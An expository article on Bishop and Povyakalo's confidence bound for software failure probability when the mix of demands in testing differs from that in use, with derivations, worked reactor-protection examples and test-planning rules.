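# Bishop and Povyakalo's confidence bound for systems tested under one profile and used under another

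## What does a run of tests without failure prove, and for which use?

Statistical testing estimates how often software will fail. Engineers run the software on many random inputs that imitate its real use, then calculate from the number of failures how high the true failure rate could be. In safety work that number is usually zero, because a team that sees a failure corrects the software and restarts the test. A run without failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but the standard calculation holds only if the software later receives the same mix of inputs as in the tests. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) calculated a bound that holds when the mix changes.

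Peter Bishop is a professor at City St George's, University of London, and chief scientist of the safety consultancy Adelard. Earlier, he was heavily involved in assessing the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Andrey Povyakalo is a senior lecturer at the same university. He took his doctorate at the Institute of Nuclear Power Engineering in Obninsk, Russia, and taught there before moving to London in 2001.

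Their example is a reactor protection system, which monitors temperature, pressure, neutron flux and other readings, and trips the reactor (shuts it down) when a reading leaves the safe range. Many kinds of incident can cause that, such as a loss of coolant or a failed pump, and each affects the readings differently. A British nuclear plant needs a probabilistic safety assessment, which must include the probability that the protection system fails when needed. Engineers have accepted methods for estimating the hardware's contribution to that probability, and statistical testing is one way to estimate the software's.

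A demand is an occasion on which the system must act, such as an incident that requires a shutdown. Demands of the same kind form a demand class, and the classes do not overlap. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on a randomly occurring demand. The operational profile is the share p_i of each class i in actual use. The test profile is the share n_i/N of each class among the tests, where n_i is the number of tests of class i and N is the total number of tests.

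Software given the same sequence of inputs fails every time or never, so chance enters only through which inputs arrive. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, write that reliability depends on how likely normal operation is to hit a defective region of the input space. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, gives an example from the energy company EDF's British nuclear plants, where a detector had to raise an alarm when strain changed by more than 60 units in 7 seconds. In tests it missed certain changes just beyond that threshold, because an undocumented feature rounded a time setting down to the nearest 5 seconds. How often such a detector fails in service depends on how often strain changes at that rate. A pfd therefore depends on both the program and the profile it is used under.

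### The bound from N tests without failure

Suppose the true pfd is q. One test passes with probability 1 − q, and N independent tests all pass with probability (1 − q)^N. The larger q is, the less likely a clean run becomes. So the tester picks a small number α, say 0.01, and looks for the value of q at which the chance of a clean run has fallen to α:

(1 − q)^N = α

The solution is q = 1 − α^(1/N). A simpler form follows from the fact that 1 − q is never larger than e^(−q), which means that (1 − q)^N is never larger than e^(−qN). Setting e^(−qN) equal to α gives

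q = ln(1/α)/N

This value is slightly higher than the exact one, so the approximation is conservative. The confidence level is 1 − α, and ln(1/α) is about 4.6 for 99% confidence and about 3.0 for 95%.

The standard example is Sizewell B's computer-based protection system, which went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed pfd of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. The formula gives 4.605/5,000, or about 9.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is just below the claimed value. (The exact equation gives the same figure to two digits.) Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, give 4,603 as the smallest number of failure-free tests that would have supported the claim. They do not name the reactor they describe, but it is very likely Sizewell B. They explain that 10⁻³ was a comparatively modest target because the plant had other defences,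 including a simple secondary system without software. They also say that the utility volunteered the test, outside the licensing process, whereas Bishop and Povyakalo describe the Sizewell B test as part of a programme that the nuclear regulator required.

Stricter targets require many more tests. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) report that supporting a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without failure, and 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000.

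The 99% describes the test procedure, in which a system whose pfd is worse than the stated bound has at most a 1% chance of passing all the tests. It does not mean that there is a 99% chance that this system's pfd is below the bound. If 1,000 separately built systems each had a pfd of exactly 10⁻³, about seven would pass 5,000 tests by luck, and the stated bound of 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ would be wrong for all seven. The procedure would still have worked as designed, because it would have rejected the other 993.

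To get a probability about the particular system, one has to state what one believed about its pfd before the tests. Littlewood and Wright use a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and find that 4,602 demands without failure are enough, one fewer than the earlier figure. The two readings therefore give nearly the same number, which probably explains why people confuse them. But the uniform prior is a strange belief to hold about reactor software, because it gives a 50% chance that the system fails on more than half of all demands.

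They also warn against treating the pfd as if it were 10⁻³ after the test. Even on the more generous reading, there is a 1% chance that the true pfd is between 10⁻³ and 1, and the test gives no information about where in that range it lies. In the extreme case, where that 1% is the chance that the system always fails, it alone would add 0.01 to the expected pfd, ten times the claimed 10⁻³.

### The assumption about the mix

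IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing and attaches conditions to it. Bishop and Povyakalo give five for systems that rarely have to act:

1. The test data have the same distribution as the demands in operation.
2. The test runs are statistically independent of each other as regards the cause of a failure.
3. An adequate mechanism detects any failure that occurs.
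4. The number of tests is greater than 100.
5. No test fails.

A protection system can, by its nature, meet most of the conditions on this list. Independence is plausible because the software normally returns to the same initial state after each trip, so nothing carries over from one demand to the next. If the response also does not depend on the time since reset, testers can run demands in quick succession and finish thousands in a reasonable time. Failures are fairly easy to detect because any simulated incident that does not end in a trip is a failure. A target that requires thousands of tests also satisfies the minimum of 100.

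No test may fail, so after a failure testers usually correct the software and repeat the whole test. This is a little less safe than it sounds. Littlewood and Wright point out that even a system nobody ever repaired would eventually pass if the tester kept giving it fresh runs of 4,603 demands. An early failure is also evidence that the software is less reliable, and starting afresh ignores that evidence. Testers can deal with this by running a longer test. Under Littlewood and Wright's own rule, software that fails on the 1,000th demand must then complete 5,635 demands without failure.

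The mix of demands is harder, because it depends on the world outside the software. Somebody has to forecast how often each kind of incident will occur over the life of the plant, and the incidents that matter most are often rare, with little history to forecast from. The same system may also go into a second plant where the frequencies differ. In one of Kuball's cases, which tested motor-protection relays, the four protection functions each had a weight of 0.25 in all four operating sequences, from start-up to a depressurisation without grid power. These equal weights look more like a convention than measured frequencies. For the strain detector, the testers put faults such as a broken wire or a loss of power into about a tenth of the runs, presumably far more often than such faults occur in service. That is a sensible way to look for failures, but it moves the test profile away from the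 operational one.

Suppose a system faces only two classes of demand, incident A and incident B. The tester expects 99% of demands to be A and 1% to be B, and so runs 4,950 tests of A and 50 of B. The software handles A perfectly but fails on one in twenty occurrences of B.

| | Incident A | Incident B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 4,950 | 50 |
| Share of tests | 99% | 1% |
| Probability of failure on one demand | 0 | 0.05 |
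| Share of demands in later use | 50% | 50% |

The system passes all its tests with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%, so a clean run would not be very surprising. Under the expected mix its pfd is 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the claimed bound of 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ holds. But if the two incidents turn out to be equally common, the pfd becomes 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5 × 10⁻², about 27 times the bound. The bound fails even though the software has not changed and nobody made a mistake in the tests, because the 4,950 successes on A are no evidence about B, which was tested only 50 times.

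Ladkin and Littlewood take the strictest position, that the two distributions must be identical, not just similar. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software then stops performing its critical function. Records of past operation will usually contain no such episode, so the combination is, in the terms used here, a demand class with no tests. If a new user's inputs match the records except that this combination occasionally occurs, the software will occasionally fail, however long it ran without failure before.

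They are right that the standard bound gives no protection in such a case. But taken literally, their condition would rule out almost every claim from statistical testing, since no plant will have its incidents in exactly the forecast shares. An engineer needs to know how much of the claim still holds when the shares differ from the forecast by a given amount. The standard is of limited help here. Jones (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, compares four of its clauses. Two call for test data distributed as in operation, one for a uniform random spread over all inputs, and one for equal testing of each program property. The IEC, which publishes the standard, has revised the annex on the subject for a third edition and registered the final text for approval in June 2026.

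### Two earlier attempts to allow for a different mix

In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), Bishop tried to carry a bound from one profile to another by looking inside the program. He starts with a single fault that causes a failure on a fraction λ of tests. The probability that it causes no failure in N tests and then causes one on the next is λ(1 − λ)^N. This is small when λ is large, because the fault would probably have caused a failure already, and also when λ is very small, because the fault is unlikely to cause a failure on the next test. The probability peaks at λ = 1/(N + 1) and is always below 1/(eN), where e is about 2.718. After 5,000 tests, a fault can therefore add at most about 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability, whatever its λ. If the program started with K faults, the bound is K/(eN), which requires an estimate of K.

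A new profile changes how often each segment of the code runs. Bishop assumes that each fault sits in one segment and causes failures in proportion to how often that segment runs, and that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault. Under these assumptions, the bound is multiplied by the average ratio of new to old execution rates, weighted by segment length.

His smallest example has a root segment that always runs and two branches, and each of the three is ten lines long. In testing, 99% of runs take the first branch and 1% take the second; in use, the split is 50:50. The ratio is 1 for the root, about 0.5 for the first branch and 50 for the second. The average of the three is 17.2, so the bound is multiplied by 17.2. If tests are split 50:50 and use is split 99:1, the bound does not change.

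Bishop tried the method on a reactor-trip program with 12 known faults. He predicted a factor of about 115 for tests with inputs clustered in the middle of their range, followed by use with inputs spread evenly. The failure probability rose steeply after the switch but stayed below the rescaled bound. A second program, with 28 known faults, also behaved as predicted. This evidence comes from only two programs, and Bishop conceded that readers could find his assumptions extreme. His factor is also an average, so it can be too optimistic. In the small example, the right multiplier would be 50 rather than 17.2 if all the faults were in the neglected branch. The result also has no confidence level, so it could not directly replace a claim like the one for Sizewell B.

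The other attempt is older and needs no knowledge of the code. In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (1992), Miller, Morell and colleagues derived formulas that combine random test results with information about the input distribution and prior assumptions about the software. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, Miller and colleagues suggested discarding the test results that do not fit a changed profile. For a 50:50 profile in the two-class example above, this would keep all 50 tests of incident B and only 50 of the 4,950 tests of incident A. With 100 tests left, the bound at 99% confidence is 4.6/100, or 4.6 × 10⁻², which does cover the true pfd of 2.5 × 10⁻².

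The idea is appealing, but it discards 4,900 successful tests. Miller and colleagues also gave no formal justification for it, and they meant it as a way to prepare data for a Bayesian analysis, whose result depends partly on the prior. Bishop and Povyakalo supplied a justification 25 years later, with a formula that requires neither a prior nor a count of the faults.

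## How is the bound for a different mix of demands derived?

Bishop and Povyakalo start by giving each demand class its own pfd. With m classes, q_i is the chance that the system fails on a demand of class i. Nobody knows these values. The pfd of the whole system is their average, weighted by the operational shares p_i:

Σ p_i q_i

The n_i tests of class i all pass with probability (1 − q_i)^n_i, so for independent tests the chance of a clean run over all classes is

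∏ (1 − q_i)^n_i

The same q_i appears in both expressions, so the derivation assumes that each class has the same failure probability in testing and in use, and that only the shares of the classes may change. Bishop and Povyakalo leave this assumption implicit. It would be wrong if, for example, the simulated coolant leaks were all large and the real ones were mostly small.

### The class pfds that a clean run leaves possible

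After a test run with no failures, the tester keeps every combination of class pfds under which such a run had a probability of at least α. The bound is the largest value of Σ p_i q_i among these combinations.

The earlier example had 4,950 tests on incident A and 50 on incident B, with 99% confidence. In one remaining combination, the system fails only on A, with probability 9.3 × 10⁻⁴. In another, it fails only on B, with probability 0.088. The two give nearly the same system pfd under the expected mix of 99% A and 1% B (9.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 8.8 × 10⁻⁴), but very different ones under an even mix (4.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.4 × 10⁻²). The set of remaining combinations depends only on the tests, so a new mix changes only the weights on the failure probabilities for A and B.

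The bound is valid because the chance of a false claim is at most α. If the true class pfds are among the remaining combinations, the bound is correct, since it is the largest system pfd that any of them gives. If they are not, the chance of a clean run, and so of the tester stating the bound, was below α. This is the usual requirement for validity. Learned-Miller and Bissias (2025), in *On the admissibility of bounds on the mean of discrete, scalar probability distributions*, call a bound valid if its error rate is at most α for every distribution that could have produced the data.

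They trace the general method to the statistician Robert Buehler, who published it in 1957. Buehler orders all possible test results from best to worst. He then considers every set of parameters that gives the observed result or a better one a chance of at least α, and takes the worst value of the quantity of interest among them. No result is better than a clean run, so for a clean run his method reduces to the one above. According to Lloyd and Kabaila's *Letter to the Editor* (2010), Buehler illustrated his method with the reliability of a parallel system, and it was virtually unknown outside the reliability literature for over 40 years. Bishop and Povyakalo do not cite him. They build instead on Neyman and Pearson's theory of hypothesis tests, and keep the values that such a test would not reject.

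No valid method can give a smaller bound when the tests produce no failures. If one did, a system with some combination of class pfds would have a pfd above that bound and still pass every test with probability greater than α. The method's error rate for that system would then exceed α.

A cruder method would calculate a separate bound for each class, ln(1/α)/n_i, and average these bounds with the weights p_i. The result is safe but much looser than the evidence justifies. When the profiles match, it is m times the standard bound, because the method allows every class to be at its own bound at once, even though such a system would pass all the tests with a probability of only about α^m.

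### From the exact problem to a formula

Bishop and Povyakalo looked for the exact maximum with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for maximising a quantity under a constraint. Each non-empty subset of the classes can give one candidate solution, in which the system fails only on the classes in that subset. With m classes there are up to 2^m − 1 candidates, or 31 for five classes and more than 10¹⁵ for fifty. The largest depends on the shares and the numbers of tests. (The appendix to their accepted manuscript gives the smallest candidate as the solution, a misprint for the largest.) A computer can solve any particular case, but they wanted a formula that shows how the bound changes with the profile.

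The exact problem is easier than the number of candidates suggests. Raising q_i increases the system pfd and lowers the chance of a failure-free run. The gain in pfd per unit fall in the logarithm of that chance is p_i(1 − q_i)/n_i. At the maximum, this ratio is the same for every class on which the system fails and no higher for the others, so the failing classes are always those with the largest p_i/n_i. Sorting the classes by p_i/n_i therefore leaves only m candidates.

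To get a single formula, Bishop and Povyakalo replace each factor (1 − q_i)^n_i with e^(−n_i q_i), the same approximation as in the standard bound. The replacement is never smaller than the original, so it keeps every combination that remained before and adds some new ones. The maximum over this larger set is at least as high as the exact bound, so any error makes the bound more cautious.

With the replacement, the condition that a clean run has a chance of at least α becomes

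Σ n_i q_i ≤ ln(1/α)

The left side is the expected number of failures in the tests. The tester keeps every combination of class pfds that gives at most 3.0 expected failures for 95% confidence, or at most 4.6 for 99%. The bound is the largest value of Σ p_i q_i among those combinations.

Both sums are linear, which makes this easy. Each expected failure in class i adds p_i/n_i to the system pfd. The worst case therefore puts as many expected failures as possible into the class with the largest p_i/n_i, which is the class with the fewest tests relative to its use. Call this class k. If all ln(1/α) expected failures fit into it, the bound is

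q = ln(1/α) × max(p_i/n_i)

They may not all fit, because q_k cannot exceed 1. A class on which the system always fails adds p_k to the system pfd and n_k to the expected number of failures, and neither can go higher. If n_k is less than ln(1/α), part of the limit is left over and goes to the class with the next largest ratio, and so on until it runs out. Class k can hold the whole limit if

n_k ≥ ln(1/α)

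This takes three tests at 95% confidence and five at 99%. With fewer tests the formula is still safe, but the bound it gives can be much too high. Suppose class k has two tests and a share of 0.102 in use. At 95% confidence, the formula gives 0.153, although the class cannot contribute more than 0.102.

If a class has no tests, p_i/n_i is infinite and the formula can't be used, but the filling rule still works. The class contributes its whole share p_i, leaving the full limit of ln(1/α) for the other classes. For Ladkin and Littlewood's hidden maintenance mode, this raises the bound by at most 10⁻⁵ if the combination of inputs that triggers the mode makes up at most one demand in 100,000. But someone has to know that this combination exists and how rare it is.

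### The scale factor

When the two profiles match, p_i/n_i is 1/N for every class, and the formula reduces to the standard bound ln(1/α)/N. For any other profile, the result can be written as

q = S × ln(1/α)/N, where S = max of p_i/(n_i/N)

The scale factor S is the largest ratio, over all classes, of operational share to test share. It does not depend on the confidence level, and it is never below 1 because both sets of shares add up to 1. In this respect the formula is stricter than the averaging method Bishop proposed in 2002, which could lower the bound when the profile changed. In one of his examples, a branch of the program takes 70% of the runs in testing and all of the runs in use. His method gives a factor of 0.81, while S is 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

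One can also read the formula to mean that only N/S of the tests are still relevant. Suppose the tester keeps N/S tests and divides them among the classes in their operational shares, so that class i keeps p_i N/S. By the definition of S, this is never more than the n_i tests that were run, and for class k it is exactly n_k. The remaining tests match the new profile, so the standard formula gives ln(1/α) divided by N/S, the same bound as before. Miller and colleagues lacked this justification for discarding tests. The surplus tests cannot lower the bound because, in the worst case, all the failures are in class k.

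A simpler result needs neither a confidence level nor a clean run. Multiply and divide each term of the operational pfd by the test share of its class:

Σ p_i q_i = Σ [p_i/(n_i/N)] × (n_i/N) q_i ≤ S × Σ (n_i/N) q_i

The last sum is the pfd under the test profile, so the pfd in use is at most S times the pfd in testing. Bishop (2017) gave the rule in this form in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. He was replying to Derek Jones, who doubted that anyone could ever know a program's input profile. Bishop answered that it is possible in "certain highly constrained situations", such as nuclear protection, where a safety analysis quantifies how often each kind of demand occurs. He offered the inequality for cases where the actual frequencies differ from that forecast.

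In the example with incidents A and B, the pfd is 5 × 10⁻⁴ under the test profile and S is 50, so the limit is 2.5 × 10⁻². The limit equals the pfd under the even mix because the system fails only on B, the class that determines S. If some of the failures were on A, that pfd would be below the limit.

Because the inequality concerns the pfds themselves, it works with any method of bounding the pfd in testing, including Bayesian methods like Littlewood and Wright's. It also applies when some tests have failed. Suppose that one of 3,000 tests had failed and the team had not changed the software. The usual 95% bound for one failure is about 4.74/3,000, or 1.6 × 10⁻³. With a scale factor of 51, the bound in use would be about 8.1 × 10⁻².

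### A worked example with five classes

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the result with 3,000 failure-free tests, spread very unevenly over five classes of demand to match the expected profile. In actual use, the probability of a class 3 demand is 0.1 higher than expected, and that of a class 5 demand is 0.1 lower.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share in use | Ratio of shares | Relevant tests |
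|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 1 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 51 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.8 | 23.5 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1 | 1 | | 58.8 |

At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is 2.996. Under the expected profile, the bound is 2.996/3,000, or 0.9986 × 10⁻³, which is about one failure in 1,000 demands. The new profile shifts one tenth of all demands. Class 3 then has the largest ratio, so S is 51 and the bound rises to 50.9 × 10⁻³, or about one failure in 20 demands. About 59 tests under the new profile would give the same bound as the 3,000 tests under the expected one.

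Some of this increase comes from the approximation. The exact bound under the new profile is 40.1 × 10⁻³, which corresponds to a system that fails on 39% of class 3 demands and on nothing else. Such a system has a 5% chance of passing six class 3 tests. The formula uses a failure probability of 50% instead, because e^(−6q) is well above (1 − q)^6 when q is this large.

The size of this error has a simple limit. One of the combinations that remain after a clean run puts all the failures in class k, so the exact bound is at least p_k(1 − α^(1/n_k)). The formula can therefore be too high by at most

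(ln(1/α)/n_k)/(1 − α^(1/n_k)) − 1

With six tests and 95% confidence, this limit is 27%, which is also the actual error here. (As printed, the manuscript's equation would give 662% because it omits the division by n_k, but the 27% in the text is correct.) The error shrinks to about 5% with 30 tests of class k and 0.5% with 300. Under the expected profile, no class stands out as the worst, so the error is only 0.05% even though class 3 still has just six tests.

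The expression p_k(1 − α^(1/n_k)) is the exact bound in this example, but it is unsafe to use in general. It is too low when the worst case spreads the failures over several classes.

For systems that run continuously, the approximation is not needed, because a component that fails at a rate λ survives t hours of testing with probability exactly e^(−λt). Replacing numbers of tests with test hours in the same derivation gives an exact bound, provided that only one component runs at a time. Bishop and Povyakalo also apply the formula to segments of code, where p_i becomes the number of times a segment runs per execution of the program. These numbers need not add up to 1, because one execution usually passes through several segments. To keep the bound conservative, they assume that two segments never fail in the same execution.

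### Ehrenberger's formula

Wolfgang Ehrenberger, of Hochschule Fulda in Germany, had proposed a different rule in 2013, in *Anforderungsprofil von Software wechseln* ("Changing the demand profile of software"). He wanted to know when software with a long record in one application could be used in another. His bound is

q = ln(1/α) × Σ p_i²/n_i

Ehrenberger's bound for the new profile in the five-class example is 6.0 × 10⁻³. Bishop and Povyakalo's manuscript prints 2.07 × 10⁻³, probably because they left out the factor ln(1/α), since the sum alone is 2.01 × 10⁻³. Their criticism holds with either number, because both are far below the exact bound of 40.1 × 10⁻³. A system that fails on 6% of class 3 demands and on nothing else has a pfd in use of 6.1 × 10⁻³, just above Ehrenberger's bound. It passes all the tests with probability 0.94^6, or 69%, but for a valid 95% bound, a system with a pfd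 above the bound would pass with probability at most 5%.

A year later, Ehrenberger derived the formula in English in *Operating Experience of Programs and Changing Demand Profile*. His classes are execution paths, the possible routes through the program from start to end. He calculates the expected number of failures on a path by multiplying its share of runs, its failure probability and the number of runs on it. But the number of runs on a path already reflects its share, so he counts the share twice. The mistake is easy to miss because the formula gives the right answer when the profiles match. The squares then turn the sum into exactly 1/N, which agrees with the standard bound, as Ehrenberger expected.

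Ehrenberger's example has four paths and 30,000 runs. One path rises from 10% of runs to 80%, and he reports a new bound of 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, although his formula gives 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. The worst-class formula gives 8.0 × 10⁻⁴, so his result is modestly too low. When one class dominates the sum, his result is roughly p_k times the worst-class bound. It is nearly right if the neglected class makes up most of the demands in use, but about ten times too low if that class makes up only a tenth of them, as in the five-class example.

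## How should tests be planned when the operational mix is uncertain?

The bound rises after a change of profile because some class has too few tests for its new share. Planners can prevent this by giving each class enough tests for the largest share it might have, not just for the share they expect. If N tests would give the required bound under a matching profile, that bound holds for every possible mix as long as each class has

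n_i ≥ N × (largest possible share of class i)

No ratio p_i/n_i can then exceed 1/N. The largest possible shares usually add up to more than 1, so the plan needs more than N tests. The number of extra tests depends on what the planner knows about the profile, and Bishop and Povyakalo give a rule for each of three cases.

### Three ways to set the number of tests

In the first case, the planner knows that the share of class k could exceed the forecast by at most Δp. Without extra tests, the scale factor S could reach 1 + Δp/(n_k/N). To keep the bound where it was, the planner adds

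Δn_k = N × Δp

tests of that class. Bishop and Povyakalo call this padding. In the earlier example with 4,950 tests of incident A and 50 of incident B, B made up half of all demands in use instead of the expected 1%. Here Δp is 0.49, so the planner adds 2,450 tests of B. The bound of 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ then holds for any share of B from 1% to 50%. Software that fails on one in twenty occurrences of B had an 8% chance of passing the original 50 tests, but it has practically no chance of passing 2,500. If B turns out to be as rare as expected, the padding does not lower the bound.

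When there are many rare classes, it is simpler to set a minimum number of tests per class, n_min, and add tests to any class below it. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a minimum of five tests for each of 50 very rare classes adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed anyway to demonstrate a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence.

Bishop and Povyakalo call the extra work "fairly modest", but five tests for a class give little protection. In a plan of 4,600 tests, five tests protect the bound only if the class makes up no more than about one demand in 920. If one of the 50 classes made up 1% of demands, the bound would be about nine times too low. Protecting against that would take about 46 tests for each class, or 2,300 in total.

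The third rule is for a planner who has no usable forecast and knows only that no class will exceed some share p_max. To support a target pfd q_t, every class then needs

n_i = (p_max/q_t) × ln(1/α)

tests. With m classes, the total is m × p_max times the usual number. If none of 50 classes can exceed 10% of demands, a target of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence takes about 460 tests per class, or 23,000 altogether. If the planner knows nothing at all, p_max is 1 and every class needs about 4,600 tests, which makes 230,000 for 50 classes. In return, the bound holds for every mix of those classes.

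### Padding the five-class example

In the example with 3,000 tests and 95% confidence, moving a tenth of all demands to class 3 raised the bound from about 1.0 × 10⁻³ to 50.9 × 10⁻³. Now suppose any of the five classes could gain up to a tenth of all demands.

| Class | Tests | Largest possible share | Tests needed to keep the bound | Largest ratio of shares without padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
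| 1 | 234 | 0.178 | 534 | 2.28 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.280 | 840 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.102 | 306 | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.340 | 1,020 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.600 | 1,800 | 1.20 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1.500 | 4,500 | |

Padding class 3 alone takes 300 extra tests. Class 1 then becomes the worst case, with a bound about 2.3 times the original. (The manuscript gives this bound as 2.2279 × 10⁻³, but (0.178/234) × ln 20 is 2.279 × 10⁻³, which fits the manuscript's factor of 2.3.) Padding all five classes takes 1,500 extra tests and restores the original bound.

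If the planner instead ran those 1,500 tests on the expected mix, the bound would fall to 0.67 × 10⁻³ while the forecast held. After the shift to class 3, it would rise to 34 × 10⁻³, because class 3 would still have only nine tests.

Full padding is wasteful if the safety case allows some increase in the bound. Once class 3 has 135 tests, class 1 determines the worst case and more tests of class 3 do not lower it, so 129 extra tests give the same factor of 2.3 as 300. Adding 147 tests of class 3 and 33 of class 1 brings the worst case to twice the original bound, with 180 extra tests instead of 1,500. To find such a plan, the planner divides the number of tests needed for each class by the acceptable factor of increase and adds tests only to the classes that fall short.

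### Very rare classes

Bishop and Povyakalo warn that the bound is most sensitive to rare classes. If a class has an estimated share of 10⁻⁶, but the estimate could be too low by 10⁻⁴, the bound could rise about a hundredfold by their formula.

The bound can rise a hundredfold only if it starts at about 10⁻⁶, which takes more than four million tests. A class with a share of 10⁻⁶ gets one test in a million, so a plan with 4,600 tests will not include it. The class also cannot add more than its share in use, about 10⁻⁴, to the pfd, so a bound of 10⁻³ would rise to 1.1 × 10⁻³ at most.

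The same class matters more when the target is stricter. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, written for the UK's 2021 research assessment, quotes EDF's proposal to run 50,000 tests on the protection system of the Hinkley Point C plant. If no test failed, the bound at the stated 99% confidence would be 9.2 × 10⁻⁵, and an untested class with a share of 10⁻⁴ could roughly double it.

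Padding adds few tests in both cases. The rule N × Δp gives five tests for the Hinkley Point C plan and less than one for the plan with 4,600, where a single test is enough. One test provides very little evidence about how the system handles that class, but the class is so rare that little evidence is needed.

### Can anyone know the profile?

All these plans need a list of demand classes, and most need a limit on each class's share. A reviewer of Bishop and Povyakalo's paper called uncertainty about the profile "one of the main hurdles" to using this kind of testing in practice.

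Derek Jones and Bishop discussed this uncertainty in December 2017. Bishop had written that one input profile might never select the defective inputs while another always did. Jones told him that attempts to build an accurate reliability model "are doomed" unless someone can know the profile. Bishop pointed to nuclear protection and the scale factor, and offered padding tests as a remedy for departures from the forecast. Jones asked for a reference and conceded only that padding would reduce the sensitivity to "some profile changes".

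Jones is right to say "some", because padding does not help with a class that nobody has listed, or when the demands within a class change. But his first objection goes too far, because a planner who can list the classes does not need to know their shares. With p_max set to 1, the bound holds whatever the mix, and not knowing the profile only increases the number of tests needed. For a reactor protection system, the list comes from the safety analysis, and the number of classes is manageable. For a compiler or a web browser, it is hard to see how anyone could draw up a complete list of classes, each with the same failure probability in testing and in use.

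In a chapter on software reliability, Jones summed up what people know about it as "not a lot". Bishop (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, replied that the British nuclear industry uses statistical testing for safety-critical systems, "so it is not just abstract theory", and cited the 2017 paper for the effect of a changed profile.

A fixed test plan may not suit software whose profile keeps changing. In *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty*, Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) propose a two-stage Bayesian method for such software and try it on invented examples and real web services. Like padding, the method relies on information about how the input space divides into classes.

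### Other units than demands

Bishop and Povyakalo also apply their formula to programs that do not respond to separate incidents. The simplest extension replaces demand classes with classes of input that the program should treat alike. The formula stays the same, but the bound is now on the probability of failure per run.

For a segment of code, the bound depends on how often the segment runs per execution in use, divided by how often it ran in all the tests. Suppose 3,000 test runs passed, and an error-handling segment ran in only 30 of them. If that segment runs in one of every ten executions in use, the bound at 95% confidence is 3.0 × 0.1/30, or 10⁻², which is ten times the bound for a matching profile. A loop that repeats 20 times per execution does not raise the bound if it also repeated 20 times in each test run.

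Tools can count how often each segment runs, so this version doesn't require anyone to sort incidents into classes. But it makes the strong assumption that a segment fails with the same probability each time it runs, whatever data it receives. For example, EDF's strain detector missed only certain rates of change, so a new mix of rates could make it fail more often even if every line of its code ran as often as before.

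The running-time version of the bound also covers components that run at the same time. For these, it replaces p_i with a usage factor, the share of time that a component runs in use, which can exceed 1 if several copies run at once. If one copy ran for 3,000 hours without failure and the system will run three copies continuously, the bound at 95% confidence is 3 × 3.0/3,000, or about 3 × 10⁻³ failures per hour. This bound may be too high, because copies that fail at the same moment cause only one system failure.

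### Tests on separate components

Testers sometimes do not have access to the whole system. At Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, only one component was available for statistical tests. In their 2020 sequel, Bishop and Povyakalo therefore derive a bound for the system from failure-free tests of its components.

Bishop and Povyakalo look for the sets of components whose joint failure is just enough to make the system fail. For each set, they add up the tests of its members, and the smallest total, N_min, gives the bound ln(1/α)/N_min. In the worst case, all the components in that set fail on the same demands. The method does not require components to fail independently, an assumption that would be hard to defend for software because different teams often make mistakes in similar places.

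One of their examples is a protection system with three voting divisions, which fails if two of them fail. The testers run 3,000 tests in total without failure and want 95% confidence.

| Software in the three divisions | Tests per division | N_min | Bound on the pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Any split | 3,000 | 0.001 |
| Different | 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.0015 |
| Different | 100, 100 and 2,800 | 200 | 0.015 |

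A test of one division is a test of all three if they run identical software. If the software differs, the two least-tested divisions might share a fault that the third does not have, and tests of the third would then provide no evidence about that fault. The 2,800 tests in the last row are wasted in the same way as surplus tests of a common demand class.

Different software gives a worse bound, even though engineers use it to make joint failures less likely, because the bound reflects only what the tests have ruled out. Bishop and Povyakalo write that an additional limit on the proportion of joint failures could lower the bound, but that such a limit would be difficult to justify without more research.

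The sequel assumes the test profile matches the operational profile. If it does not, and all the components had the same test profile, the bound can be multiplied by the scale factor S. With three different divisions, an even split of tests and S = 2, the bound would be 0.003.

### Reported use

The evidence that engineers plan tests this way comes mainly from City University itself. In its entry for Bishop and Povyakalo's 2017 paper in the UK's 2021 research assessment, City stated that the theory was being used to optimise the tests of a nuclear protection system, in a "multi-million pound test project". City did not name the plant or say how many tests the theory saved. It also reported that the chair of a sub-group for IEC 61508 had contacted Bishop about updating the standard's guidance. Universities write these entries to show their research at its best, but City offered to provide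 contacts for both statements.

Voting on the third edition of the relevant part of IEC 61508 closed on November 13, 2026. The IEC's list of main changes includes new wording, explanations and examples for the annex on systems "proven in use", but no rule for changed profiles.

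## Does the bound hold for a learned component after distribution shift?

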